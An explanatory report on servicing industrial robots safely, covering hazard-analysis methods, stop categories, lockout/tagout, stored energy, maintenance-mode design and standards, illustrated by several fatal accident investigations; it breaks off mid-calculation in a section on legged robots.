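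System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, begins with the accidents to avoid. The team diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. It then checks each command for four problems: the controller may omit a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a safe one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or end one too soon or too late. Finally, the team works out how each problem could arise.

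In an FMEA of the part-sensor job, an analyst would ask what happens if the sensor fails with its output at "part present", and would find that the arm starts a pick. The analysis would also identify a worn gate contact or a stuck muting sensor. It could easily miss the colleague who presses reset too soon, because the reset button hasn't failed. It could also miss windup, because an analyst who enters "motor disconnected" will probably write "joint does not move" as the effect, which is true only until someone reconnects the motor.

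An analyst using STPA would ask when the command "start pick" would be unsafe. One unsafe case is when the command comes before the technician has left. The causes could include a stored request, a panel that shows the gate as closed but not whether anyone is inside, and a colleague who cannot see the fixture. STPA would be less help in predicting when the gate contacts will wear out, because it does not estimate how often parts fail.

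Ghzouli and colleagues' FMEA of their kit-picking robot lists two failures for the picking step: the robot does not pick up the item, or it drops it. Both cause a delay, and the recommended response is to stop and notify the operator after a set number of attempts. The entries do not cover someone who reaches in to free an item between attempts. Ghzouli and colleagues also report that FMEAs at the automotive company they studied relied on historical data and experience from earlier projects, which makes the method weaker for a new robot or an unusual repair.

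Peper had two teams analyse the same production system, which combined robots with guided vehicles. One team used a task-based risk assessment, the industry's standard method, which works through a list as FMEA does but starts from tasks instead of parts. In five days the team identified 500 hazards and gave unexpected movement as a cause more than 70 times, usually without explaining why the machine would move. One of the remedies was to stand clear of movement, and Peper asks how anyone could do that when the movement is unexpected.

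The other team used STPA and spent about 300 working hours over three weeks. It found that the vehicles' motors gave no feedback on the force they met, so a vehicle that hit something its scanners had missed would keep pushing at full force until it received a different command. Of the STPA team's recommendations, 29% were administrative measures such as procedures and training, and 14% proposed designing the hazard out. The first team's figures were 62% and 4%.

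The two assessments took place months apart, with an effort to limit shared staff, so that the second team would learn less from the first. The comparison favours STPA, but Leveson supervised the thesis, and it covers only one production system. *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* is therefore stronger evidence of what STPA can find than of how much better it is. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) tested STPA directly against FMEA on safety-critical software and found a smaller advantage. People using STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness on average than those using FMEA, and took 22 minutes longer.

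There is a good case for using both methods, although none of these studies compares them on a repair job. Hanna's *Risk Assessment and Safety Measures for Intelligent and Collaborative Automation* (2023) combines a method based on component reliability with one based on systems theory. Stefanakos and colleagues similarly used a set of prompts (omission, commission, early, late and value) to look for technical and procedural faults, and STPA to look for unsafe actions by patients and radiographers.

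FMEA is the natural way for a maintenance team to list what happens when an input is missing. STPA is better suited to identifying who or what might re-arm or suppress a response at the wrong moment. Its results depend on the control diagram, and *Physical AI* warns that STPA cannot guarantee a complete model. If nobody has drawn the gripper's automatic retry on the diagram, the team will not find it through STPA, but they probably will by unplugging the finger sensor in an empty cell.

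## Stopping the machine and removing its energy

In the example cell, the technician replacing the part sensor was relying on a protective stop. Opening the gate had halted the robot but left it powered, and a colleague could restart it from the panel. To work safely inside the cell, she also needed to remove the energy that could move the machine and make sure nobody could restore that energy.

### What stays on after a stop

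Standards for the electrical equipment of machines define three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine coasts to rest or its brakes halt it. A category 1 stop slows the machine under power and cuts the power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under power but leaves the power on afterwards.

An emergency stop, which a person triggers to avert danger, must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop can be any of the three categories. OSHA's robot manual describes a category 2 protective stop for robots that share their space with people. The motors stay powered, and the robot may resume without anyone pressing restart if its sensors confirm that nobody is in the space. This saves time and reduces wear on the switches, but it is a poor safeguard during maintenance because the sensor that detects people may be the part under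 repair.

Many motor drives have these stops built in. Safe torque off prevents the drive from supplying the current the motor needs to produce torque. Safe stop 1 slows the motor under control and then applies safe torque off. Safe operating stop keeps the motor powered to hold its position and monitors it for movement. The drive can remain connected to the mains during any of these stops, so the wiring in its cabinet can still give a shock.

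Isolation means physically breaking the connection to an energy source, for instance with a disconnect switch or a valve in an air line. Control circuit devices do not count as isolation, and OSHA's examples of these in a Federal Register notice (2019) include push buttons and selector switches. After an emergency stop or a protective stop, the controller is usually still running, reading its sensors and accepting commands.

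SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a death in December 2024 that closely resembles the invented example. An 18-year-old went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. A coworker who did not know anyone was inside reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed the 18-year-old.

Switching a robot to manual mode does not isolate it either. Michigan State University's *46-year-old foreman died when a robot arm activated and he was pinned* describes a cell with a two-key system. To open the gate, a worker was supposed to remove a key from the robot's control panel. Removing the key put the robot in manual mode but left its power connected. The system was faulty, and the gate opened without that key. The foreman went in to clean sensors while the robot was still in automatic mode. When he handled a sensor connector,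 the arm moved forward and pinned him in the open press.

### Lockout step by step

The US lockout/tagout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, sets out a sequence for removing a machine's energy. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019) covers the release of stored energy as well as unexpected start-up. For the part-sensor job, the sequence would go roughly as follows.

1. **Prepare.** The technician finds out what kinds of energy the cell contains, how much of each, and how to control them. The robot and the conveyor may have separate electrical supplies, the gripper uses compressed air, and the raised arm can fall.
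2. **Notify.** She tells the people who operate the cell or work near it that she is about to lock it out. This includes the colleague who might otherwise press reset.
3. **Shut down.** She stops the cell by its normal procedure. The rule requires an orderly shutdown so that stopping the machine does not create a new danger.
4. **Isolate.** She opens the electrical disconnects and closes the air valve.
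5. **Lock.** She puts her own lock on each of these devices and keeps the key. If other people are working in the cell, they need locks of their own or an equivalent group procedure. A tag identifies whoever applied the lock.
6. **Release stored energy.** She bleeds the air line, waits for the capacitors to discharge, and lowers or props the arm.
7. **Verify.** After checking that everyone is clear, she tries to start the machine and then returns the control to "off". If energy could build up again, she has to keep checking until the job is finished.

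An interlock can make the last step misleading, because the start button does nothing while the gate is open, even if the robot has full power. The technician could then wrongly conclude that she had isolated the machine. She should close the gate with everyone outside before trying the start button, and also measure the voltage. Testing the automatic triggers is also worthwhile, for instance by blocking the part sensor's beam from a safe distance, because a machine may respond to a sensor without anyone pressing start.

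### The minor-servicing exception and the word "unexpected"

The rule exempts minor tool changes, adjustments and similar servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to using the machine for production, and if the employer protects workers effectively in some other way. Clearing scraps from a machine every few minutes with a long-handled tool might qualify. OSHA refused the exception for the jammed grease robot at General Motors, partly because the alternative measures did not protect workers effectively.

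Employers have also relied on the word "unexpected". In the General Motors case, the Secretary of Labor, who oversees OSHA, first argued that the rule covered any "unintended" start-up, then on appeal proposed "unanticipated" or "unplanned-for". The Sixth Circuit said those words would extend the rule to virtually every machine, whether or not workers had time to get clear. In its view, a start-up is not "unexpected" if workers are warned, because the word implies surprise. The court noted that the rule italicises the word twice, and told the Secretary to change the rule if he wanted a broader one.

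OSHA tried to do this in 2016 by proposing to delete the word. According to EHS Today's *What's On the Horizon for OSHA's Lockout Standard?*, the agency announced in 2019 that it could not yet make a final decision and was neither withdrawing the proposal nor putting it into effect. It acknowledged "overwhelming opposition" but maintained that the General Motors decisions had misread the rule. SGIA (2019), a printing trade association that had lobbied against the deletion, said the word allows printers to run their equipment economically and safely.

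The court's reading has some support in the text, since the word "unexpected" would add little under OSHA's reading. It is a weaker guide to safety because it assumes that the person inside will notice the warning, understand it and be able to leave in time. In the December 2024 death, a colleague restarted the robot from the control panel, which is how the court expected a restart to happen, although that machine may have given less warning than General Motors' did. Even Keller and Heckman, a law firm that advises employers, is cautious. Its *Why Did OSHA Propose to Remove the Principle of "Unexpected Energization"* notes that the firm has not advocated relying on warnings alone and prefers to read the decisions as allowing reliable safety circuits that effectively protect workers.

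### Energy that survives a power cut

Compressed air can stay trapped between a closed supply valve and a gripper. OSHA's manual gives 80 to 90 psi, or about 6 bar, as a typical pressure for robot grippers. At that pressure, a cylinder 50 mm across pushes with nearly 1,200 newtons, about the weight of a 120 kg object. Bleeding the air removes that force, but it may also open the gripper, so the technician first has to remove or support whatever the gripper is holding.

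Large arms often have springs that carry part of their weight. If someone disconnects the motor or removes the tool at the end of the arm, the springs may push the arm upwards. The technician has to restrain the joint or release the springs' tension by the manufacturer's method before taking anything apart.

The capacitors in a motor drive stay charged after the mains goes off. The energy in a capacitor is

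E = ½CV²

where C is its capacitance and V the voltage across it. A 1,000-microfarad capacitor charged to 565 volts, a typical level for a drive on a 400-volt supply, holds about 160 joules, enough to kill. Drives usually have a resistor that drains the charge. With a 50,000-ohm resistor, the voltage takes nearly two minutes to fall below 60 volts. If the resistor has failed, the charge can last much longer, so a technician needs to measure the voltage as well as wait.

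Mobile robots carry batteries, so disconnecting the charger does not isolate them. The technician has to open and lock the battery disconnect, but the battery's terminals stay live. A backup battery in a control cabinet can also keep a controller running after the building's supply is off.

### When cutting power is the wrong first act

Removing power can let a part fall if only power was holding it up. Most robot joints have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails, so an arm normally stays up. It can still fall if a brake is worn, if someone presses the brake-release button, or if a technician removes a motor that contains the brake.

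Suppose that someone releases the brake on an arm section half a metre above a fixture. If it falls freely:

time to fall = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 0.5 / 9.81) = 0.32 s

speed on impact = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 0.5) = 3.1 m/s

Here h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. People usually take about 0.2 seconds to start reacting to something they see, which leaves about a tenth of a second to pull a hand away. The impact speed is 12 times the 0.25 m/s limit that OSHA's manual gives for a robot in manual mode. A 20 kg section lands with about 98 joules of energy, and stopping it within one centimetre takes an average force of about 10,000 newtons.

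Even a working brake takes a moment to close. If safe torque off removes the motor's support 0.1 seconds before the brake grips, a freely falling load drops about 5 cm. Friction in the gears would slow a real arm, often considerably, but the tip of an arm that swings down from a joint can accelerate faster than a freely falling object.

The technician should therefore not cut power first when only the power is reliably holding up a load. Before shutting down, the technician should use the power to lower the arm onto a solid support, or prop it. The same applies to magnetic grippers that drop their parts when the current stops, and to legged robots, which can fall over. A heavy spinning part may also take longer to stop without power than with controlled braking, which is a reason to choose a category 1 stop.

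If a machine is moving towards someone, pressing the emergency stop is still the right response. Once it has trapped someone, a stop may end the squeezing but may also lock its arm in place with the person underneath. The cell's designer has to provide a way to move the arm off the person.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the first publicly documented investigation of a robot death in the United States. In July 1984, a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience entered a hydraulic robot's working area while the robot was running. He had an air hose with him, and coworkers thought he might have been cleaning scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole", which the plant had installed to limit erratic arm movements. The robot stalled but kept pressing on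 his chest as its program continued to drive it along its path.

A neighbouring operator noticed that the air hose had been hissing for 10 to 15 minutes and went to look. Coworkers tried and failed to move the robot away with its teach pendant, a hand-held programming control. The director of manufacturing then moved it with a pendant from another robot. The injured man died five days later.

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the victim's own behaviour may have been the main cause, since his training had warned him not to enter. But the interlocked gate had a 32-inch opening beside it, and the safety pole created the pinch point where the robot crushed him. They also suggested software that reverses a robot when it meets an obstruction, a reflex that might have released him without anyone needing a pendant.

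The foreman who died in Michigan was the only person on his shift who knew the code for moving the robot with its pendant, so his coworkers had to wait for someone from another shift. A rescue plan therefore has to cover who can move the machine and with what, as well as how to stop it.

### Three deaths and the missed steps

NIOSH investigates workplace deaths, partly through state agencies. Layne groups three of its later robot cases with the 1984 death because nobody had properly powered down or locked out the robot in any of them. But lockout would have worked differently in each case.

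The light-sensor death mentioned earlier happened at a Nebraska meat-packing plant in 1999. The Nebraska Department of Labor's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (1999) explains that a technician had switched off the conveyor he was repairing, but not the carousel beside it or the platform that loaded boxes into the carousel. The victim, a carousel operator, had apparently stepped onto a second conveyor to get a better view. A light sensor there, meant to detect boxes, brought the 300-pound platform down 10 to 15 feet onto his head. A worker went to cut the power, but the platform stayed on top of the victim until someone cycled the main controls.

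The isolation step was missed. Instructions posted on the conveyor told workers to lock the carousel's panel, which would also have removed power from the platform. The technician could have caught the mistake by clearing the area and blocking the beam with a box to verify isolation. Telling the operators to stay away might also have saved the victim, who had no lock of his own to apply.

The same kind of accident has happened since. Food Manufacturing's *Tyson to Pay Nearly $28K Following Probe into Worker's Death* reports that a sensor at a Tyson plant in Nebraska caused a crane to come down on a worker who was servicing a pallet-moving machine. OSHA cited the company for failing to implement procedures to control hazardous energy.

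In Michigan in 2001, a robot killed a 29-year-old worker who had set up a plastic-moulding machine a few days earlier. MIFACE's *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, by the state's fatality investigators, says that he had clocked out and was apparently looking for borrowed tools. Video shows him looking through the closed gate for about 12 seconds. He then climbed the machine and put his head in the robot's path. The robot, which collected a part about every 50 seconds, made its normal trip and crushed him against its frame.

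Shutting down the robot would have prevented this death, and so would opening the gate, because the gate's interlock also stopped the robot. The man had passed his lockout training but probably did not think of looking for tools as servicing. A lockout procedure does little for someone who does not realise his task requires it. A guard around the robot's path would have been more reliable, but the company had added the robot six to eight months earlier without assessing its risks and had left its path unguarded. The state issued no citations.

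The third death occurred in December 2015 at a water-bottling company in Washington State and involved a driverless forklift guided by lasers and reflectors. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off pallets and stuck to the forks. When the safety sensors detected a strip as an obstacle, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm. According to NIOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, investigators believe the victim reached under the raised forks to remove a strip, where the sensors could not detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed its task and lowered the forks onto him.

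In this case, the vehicle was not shut down. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers should press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. Doing so would have kept the vehicle from resuming until someone reset it manually, but it would not have isolated the battery or protected anyone from forks falling because of a hydraulic leak. For a longer repair, releasing stored energy would mean lowering the forks to the floor or blocking them. The investigators recommended putting the manufacturer's requirements into the company's written procedures and training workers on them.

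### Does full lockout invite bypassing?

A common objection to lockout is that a technician cannot find an electrical fault in a machine with no power. A sensor that fails only when the arm moves will look normal during lockout, so workers who have to lock out every time will eventually stop doing it.

The rule allows temporary power for tests, which partly solves this problem. Workers clear away tools, get everyone out, remove the locks, run the test, then cut the power and lock the machine again before going back in. This works when someone can watch the fault from outside the fence, and OSHA's manual notes that robot controllers can often diagnose their own faults. If the fault is intermittent, however, a technician might have to repeat the sequence many times. A few tasks need both power and a person inside, and these require other protections.

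The evidence on bypassing is mostly indirect. At the Nebraska plant, the penalty for violating lockout was dismissal, and the company had a record of enforcing it. The technician still left the carousel on, perhaps because its panel was on the floor below while the conveyor's switch was right beside him. The investigators did not record his reason. Putting the right switch within reach would probably prevent more bypassing than a harsher penalty.

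Citations are weak evidence of how often workers skip lockout. Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) reports that missing paperwork, not missing locks, accounted for more than 70% of 4,771 violations. Inspectors can check for paperwork at any time, but they can catch someone working on a live machine only if they are there when it happens.

A better response to the objection is to design a quicker method that still gives the worker control of the restart. In 2016, OSHA allowed the steelmaker Nucor to use one for grinding the rolls of a mill. The method combined self-monitoring safety relays with a trapped key, without which nobody could restart the machine. According to the Federal Register notice, OSHA checked that workers kept control of the key, that they could test the shutdown by trying to start the machine, and that supervisors could identify everyone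 exposed before a restart. OSHA also concluded that a fault such as a welded relay contact would not cause a dangerous failure without alerting workers.

The Michigan foreman's cell also used keys, but its key system had failed and the gate opened anyway. Even a working system would only have put the robot in manual mode. Key systems can therefore replace lockout only if they reliably stop the hazardous movement and reveal their own faults.

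OSHA's notice suggests that such systems mostly suit tasks like setting up a machine, where nobody has to dismantle much of it or enter a space that is hard to leave quickly. A technician lying under raised forks or leaning into a press would still need the power locked off and a solid support under anything that could fall.

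## Working inside the machine with the power on

Some jobs need both a powered machine and a person within its reach. To teach a robot a new position, a programmer drives the arm there with a teach pendant and stores the joint angles, usually standing close enough to see whether the gripper lines up with the part. A person may also need to stand this close to test a changed program, recalibrate a tool, or find a fault, such as a cable that loses contact only when the arm bends it.

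Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found in *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis* that the most common cause of robot accidents in Japan was people entering the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. Some of them could presumably have switched the robot off first. Before anyone goes in with the power on, it is worth checking whether a camera, a longer cable or the controller's fault log would let them do the job from outside the fence.

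OSHA recommends manual mode for the jobs that remain, but workers can still make mistakes when using it. A worker who tells the arm to go left may see it go right, because left and right depend on how the robot is mounted. In one of OSHA's accident examples, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. Possible causes include a poor view of the robot, unfamiliarity with the program, and a pendant without an enabling device, which is a hand-held switch that permits motion only in its middle position.

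### Building the maintenance mode

Suppose the technician in the example cell has replaced the part sensor, but its signal still drops out when the arm moves. She has to watch the connector up close while the arm is moving.

She starts at the mode selector outside the fence, turns its key from automatic to manual, and takes the key with her. This ends the production program, and nobody else can return the cell to automatic while she has the key. A password can replace the key, but a colleague who knows it could change the mode back without her noticing. The selector has to control everything that can reach her, including the conveyor and any neighbouring robot.

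Her pendant then becomes the single point of control. The controller ignores commands from the panel's start button, the production software and anyone connected remotely. It also has to ignore production triggers from sensors, or wiggling the connector could start a pick.

In this mode the controller limits the arm to 250 mm/s, and the arm moves only while she presses a direction button (hold-to-run control). Without hold-to-run control, one accidental touch could start a movement that continues to its end.

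She holds the enabling device, often a switch on the back of the pendant, in her other hand. It permits movement but does not start it. She needs both controls in case one fails or she presses it by mistake. If a direction button sticks, releasing the enabling device still stops the arm, and if she squeezes the enabling device by habit, nothing moves until she chooses a direction. Anyone who must be inside with her also needs an enabling device, because hers responds only to her grip.

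When she has finished, she leaves the cell, checks that it is empty, closes the gate and presses reset outside the fence. She turns the key back to automatic only after these steps. Changing the mode must not start the robot, so production resumes only after a separate start command. The controller should also discard any pick request it stored while she was working.

### Why the enabling device has three positions

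A simple dead man's switch has two positions and stops the machine when someone lets go. That protects a person who faints or drops the pendant. But people who are startled or in pain may tighten their grip, and an electric shock can make the hand muscles contract, so a two-position switch would let the arm keep moving.

A three-position switch permits motion only in its middle position. It is off when released, a light squeeze moves it to the middle, and a hard squeeze pushes it past the middle and turns it off again. The switch passes back through the middle as the hand relaxes after a hard squeeze, so designers build it not to permit motion on the way back. The person has to release it fully and squeeze again.

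The switch cannot protect someone who freezes with a steady grip or never notices the arm coming. People can also defeat it by taping or wedging it in the middle position. A designer can make this less likely by choosing a comfortable switch, since a stiff one tires the hand during a long job and gives the user a reason to tape it.

### How far the arm travels before it stops

If it takes 0.4 seconds from the moment of surprise until the arm stands still, the distance it covers is

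distance = speed × time

at 250 mm/s: 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 m

at 2 m/s: 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 m

At reduced speed, the arm travels about the width of a hand. At 2 m/s, a plausible production speed, it travels more than the length of most people's arms. These distances are for an arm that keeps its speed for the whole 0.4 seconds. If it slows evenly to a stop over the last 0.1 seconds, they fall slightly, to 0.09 m and 0.7 m.

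The 0.4 seconds is optimistic. A person needs about half of it to begin reacting, which leaves 0.2 seconds for the hand to move, the controller to respond and the arm to brake. A technician who is looking at a connector may take a full second. In that second, the arm travels 0.25 m at reduced speed or 2 m at production speed.

Reduced speed therefore does not guarantee that the arm will stop in time. If a hand is 5 cm away, the arm must move no faster than 0.05 m / 0.4 s = 0.125 m/s, half the limit, to stop before touching it. But reduced speed does make a blow much weaker, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A 20 kg mass carries 0.6 joules at 0.25 m/s and 40 joules at 2 m/s.

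Some faults appear only at production speed. The safest way to find them is to run the cell with everyone outside and record it on video. If someone has to be inside, the distances above show how much clear space they need.

### Which reflexes to leave on

Switching off every automatic response in maintenance mode would prevent false starts but also remove the protections. Leaving them all on would keep the production responses that make the machine move by itself. The team therefore has to choose a setting for each response in its inventory. The settings below are a suggested starting point for a fixed arm and do not come from a standard.

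| Automatic response | Setting in maintenance mode | Cost of that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | On | Can leave the arm resting against a trapped person |
| Stop when the gate opens | Suspended at the technician's gate, where the enabling device replaces it | Someone else can follow her in without stopping the robot |
| Stop on collision | On, at a lower force threshold | False stops when she handles the arm |
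| Retraction after a collision | Suspended, with a button to back the arm away | The arm stays where it hit until someone moves it |
| Restart when a sensor clears | Suspended | Someone has to restart the machine after every stop |
| Gripper retries and other production responses | Suspended | She may not be able to reproduce a fault that occurs only in the full sequence |
| Stop when the pendant loses its connection | On | A weak wireless link interrupts the work |
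| Holding the arm up against gravity | On | The motors stay powered and resist anyone who pushes the arm |

Retraction after a collision is the hardest of these reflexes to decide on. In production, it is usually reasonable for the arm to retrace its path, because it came that way without hitting anything. During maintenance, a second person may have stepped in behind it. If that person's chest is 15 cm from the arm and a fence post is at their back, an arm retracting at 250 mm/s reaches them in 0.6 seconds. At 2 m/s, it takes less than a tenth of a second. The technician holding the enabling device may be looking at the colleague whom the arm hit first, and so may not stop it in time.

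Suspending retraction can also cause serious harm. According to the CDC, when the stalled robot pinned the die-casting operator in 1984, he went into cardiopulmonary arrest, yet the medical examiner found no physical signs of crush injury and X-rays of his bones and organs were negative. A stationary arm can evidently kill by pressure alone. If a designer turns off automatic retraction, the stopped arm should exert very little force, and people nearby need a quick way to move it.

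A person inside the machine can choose which way the arm should back off, while the controller generally cannot detect where everyone is standing. This favours a manual release at reduced speed over automatic retraction. The manual release works only if the trapped person or a colleague can reach the control, so the team should test the release before the job starts.

### What the standards and EU law require

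ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tools, fences and other machines. New editions of both came out in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has separate clauses on operating modes, single point of control, the enabling function and restart interlocks, which keep a stopped machine from starting again until someone resets it. Another clause is on moving the robot without drive power, which the instruction handbook must also cover.

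Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, summarises the changes to the standards in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Part 2 now lists safety functions individually and gives each a default performance level, a grade from a to e for how unlikely the function is to fail dangerously. The reduced-speed function is mandatory, with a limit of 250 mm/s and a default level of d. The enabling function, which triggers a protective stop, has the same default level and is mandatory under certain conditions.

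Emergency stops and protective stops are both mandatory, but the emergency stop has a lower default level, c. One probable reason is that a technician depends on the enabling device throughout a job, whereas the emergency stop is a backup that someone has to reach and press. Designers can use other levels if they do a fuller risk assessment.

The new edition also calls for a normal stop, which halts the machine safely at the end of a shift without, for example, dropping its load. Umbreit explains that this should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Part 1 does not apply to robots manufactured before its publication, so older robots may lack some of these functions.

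The matching US standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both ISO parts. It is voluntary, and OSHA's robot manual still refers to the 2012 edition.

On 7 September 2026, the EU listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. A manufacturer who follows them is therefore legally presumed to meet the directive's requirements that they cover. National standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards. But Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, so manufacturers selling machines after that date need to check that the standards are also listed under the regulation.

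The regulation largely keeps the directive's rules on modes, starting and stopping. A machine whose modes call for different protective measures needs a selector that locks in each position. If the machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, selecting that mode must do four things at once:

- disable every other mode;
- allow dangerous functions only while someone holds a control;
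- allow them only under reduced-risk conditions, without hazards from linked sequences;
- prevent anyone from setting off a dangerous function by acting on a sensor, deliberately or by accident.

If a machine cannot meet all four conditions, the selector has to activate other measures that make the work area safe. The person making the adjustment must also be able to control the parts they are working on from where they stand.

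The condition about sensors matters most for defensive reflexes. If someone had selected the right mode, it would rule out a movement like the one that killed the Michigan foreman as he handled a sensor connector, but his robot was still in automatic.

The regulation requires a deliberate action on a control to restart a machine, whatever caused the stop. In automatic mode, a machine may restart by itself if this creates no hazardous situation. That exception suits a fenced cell with nobody in it, but it is no longer safe once a technician enters by a route the controller does not monitor. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. If a stop leaves the motors powered, the machine must monitor that it stays stopped.

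### Kenji Urada, 1981

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese factory, died in July 1981 while inspecting and servicing equipment beside a faulty robot. *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, describes a mechanic crushed between a robot and a processing machine but does not name him.

How the robot started moving is less certain. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, a secondary account, Urada jumped over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if opened, then accidentally activated the arm while it was in manual mode. His colleagues reportedly did not know that opening the fence would stop the robot. If this account is accurate, manual mode alone did not protect him. Hold-to-run control might have stopped the arm when he lost contact with the button, and an enabling device would probably have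 prevented the accidental start.

The Reuters report covered a warning from the International Labour Organization, which blamed most robot mishaps on human error and urged designers to guard against people and robots straying into each other's working areas. Around that time, Japan had more than 90,000 robots, and Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues observed in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* that workers still did many kinds of manual work around them. In 1983 Japan amended its safety rules to keep pace with robots and designated more types of work as "dangerous or harmful", according to *Labor Law*, a review in a Waseda University bulletin.

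### Wanda Holbrook, 2015

Wanda Holbrook, the worker described earlier who stepped over a lowered safety door, was a 57-year-old maintenance technician. She died on 7 July 2015 at a car-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan. Her husband sued several companies, and *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, is the main account of her death. It describes the events that both sides agreed were most likely, though no jury had tested that account.

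The line made trailer hitches in six zones, separated by walls that lowered to let parts through. A robot in zone 150 had reached over the wall into zone 140 to collect a welded hitch. The hitch was misaligned, and the robot stopped with its arm stretched across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 through its door, which stopped the robots there. The wall between the two zones should then have risen, but the stalled arm was in the way.

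Under the plant's procedure, she should have gone out and around to zone 140, pressed a request button and waited for a green light. Instead, she climbed over the wall with the stalled robot's pendant. Zone 140 still had power, and the wall on its far side stayed down, so robots from zone 130 could still reach in. She moved the stalled robot out of the way. The sensors in zone 140 then appear to have falsely registered an empty fixture, and a robot from zone 130 brought in another hitch and crushed her head against the one already there.

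A witness testified that the sensors could report a fixture as empty if the hitch in it shifted by four millimetres or rocked. Holbrook may therefore have triggered the fatal movement by freeing the stuck robot, although the court did not decide this. Michigan State University's *Case 404* differs on one point, stating that the stalled robot was still in the welding cell when the other arrived, even though the door programming was supposed to keep both robots from being there at once.

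Holbrook's pendant let her control the robot she was repairing, but the production program still controlled the one that killed her. A single point of control would have protected her only if it had covered every robot that could reach zone 140.

Within hours, the line was running a new program that shut down at least zones 130, 140 and 150 together whenever anyone opened any door. Holbrook had opened the door to zone 150, so this program would have stopped the robot that killed her even though she climbed the wall.

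Her husband argued that the original zone-by-zone shutdown was negligent. The judge did not decide whether it was, but she held that the shutdown program was part of the line's design, so he could challenge it only through a product liability claim. She dismissed the claims against Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered the line, but allowed the product liability claims to continue against Prodomax, which had designed and built it.

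Prodomax argued that it was not liable because Holbrook misused the line in a way the company could not have foreseen. Her husband accepted that climbing the wall was misuse. But Prodomax's engineering manager testified that the walls were meant to keep people from crossing between zones even when lowered. In zone 150, the lowered wall stood only 37 inches above a platform in front of it. The judge concluded that Prodomax had foreseen the climb.

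Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* refers to a "faulty robot" and a "malfunctioning robot" in its summaries of the case. The 2021 opinion instead describes a robot that carried out its program in response to a misleading sensor signal. Law360 also reports that the court released one robot maker in 2019 because none of its machines were involved.

State inspectors cited the plant for one serious violation, failing to use lockout during minor adjustments in the robot cells. They proposed a $7,000 fine and believed a lockout device could have halted the machine, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. The plant's procedure called for a tagged lock that held the zone door open, which prevents an automatic restart in the zone but does not isolate the power.

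### Why people defeat interlocks

In the best-known survey of the problem, Germany's accident insurers estimated in 2006 that workers had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or occasionally. The figure covers metalworking machines in general, so the share for robot cells could be quite different. Still, it suggests that bypassing is too common to blame on a few reckless people.

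An interlock often makes a job slower or harder. Opening the gate may stop the whole line, lose the robot's place in its program or hide the fault the technician came to find. If the approved way in takes three minutes, a shortcut takes ten seconds, and the line jams ten times in a shift, the shortcut saves about 28 minutes per shift, and on most days nothing goes wrong. Nobody knows why Holbrook climbed the wall, but the approved route was longer.

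Designers can make tampering harder by mounting gate switches out of reach and using coded switches that respond only to a matching part on the gate. The controller can also detect signs of a bypass. If a cell jams every day but its gate switch has not changed state for a week, someone is probably getting in another way.

Better switches would not have helped in the deaths described here. By the available accounts, Urada jumped the fence and Holbrook climbed a wall inside the line. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* on the 1984 case concludes that the operator either climbed the safety rail or walked through a gap in it. The fence had a 19-inch gap at one end and the opening beside the gate. Closing the gaps and raising the barriers would have made these routes harder to use.

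Better design can also reduce the temptation. A good maintenance mode lets a technician see the fault with the gate open, and a controller that saves its place in the program makes a proper stop less disruptive. In Holbrook's case, a request button inside zone 150 that safely shut down zone 140 might have removed the need to walk around.

Prodomax told the court that it was "utterly impossible" to guard against a user determined to defeat safety devices. The judge accepted that this might be true but considered it relevant to a different legal defence. As an engineering claim, it is partly right, because a safeguard against one shortcut can make another more attractive. The new program in Ionia protects anyone who opens a door and then climbs between zones. But opening any door now stops more of the line, which can make it more tempting to climb in without opening one, and the program does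 not protect someone who does that. Floor scanners inside each zone could, as long as the maintenance mode does not switch them off for the neighbouring robots.

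## Servicing legged robots that fall when switched off

A two-legged robot falls when a technician cuts its power, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance even when it seems to be standing still. Braking every joint and switching off is the usual safe state for a robot arm bolted to the floor. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, explains that this does not solve the problem for a two-legged robot. Designers have to assume that a robot locked in one pose will topple.

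### How the robot falls

The simplest model is a uniform rod of length L = 1.7 m that tips over from almost upright while its foot stays in place. Its centre drops by L/2, and the energy this releases goes into rotation:

mgL/2 = ½ × (mL²/3) × ω²

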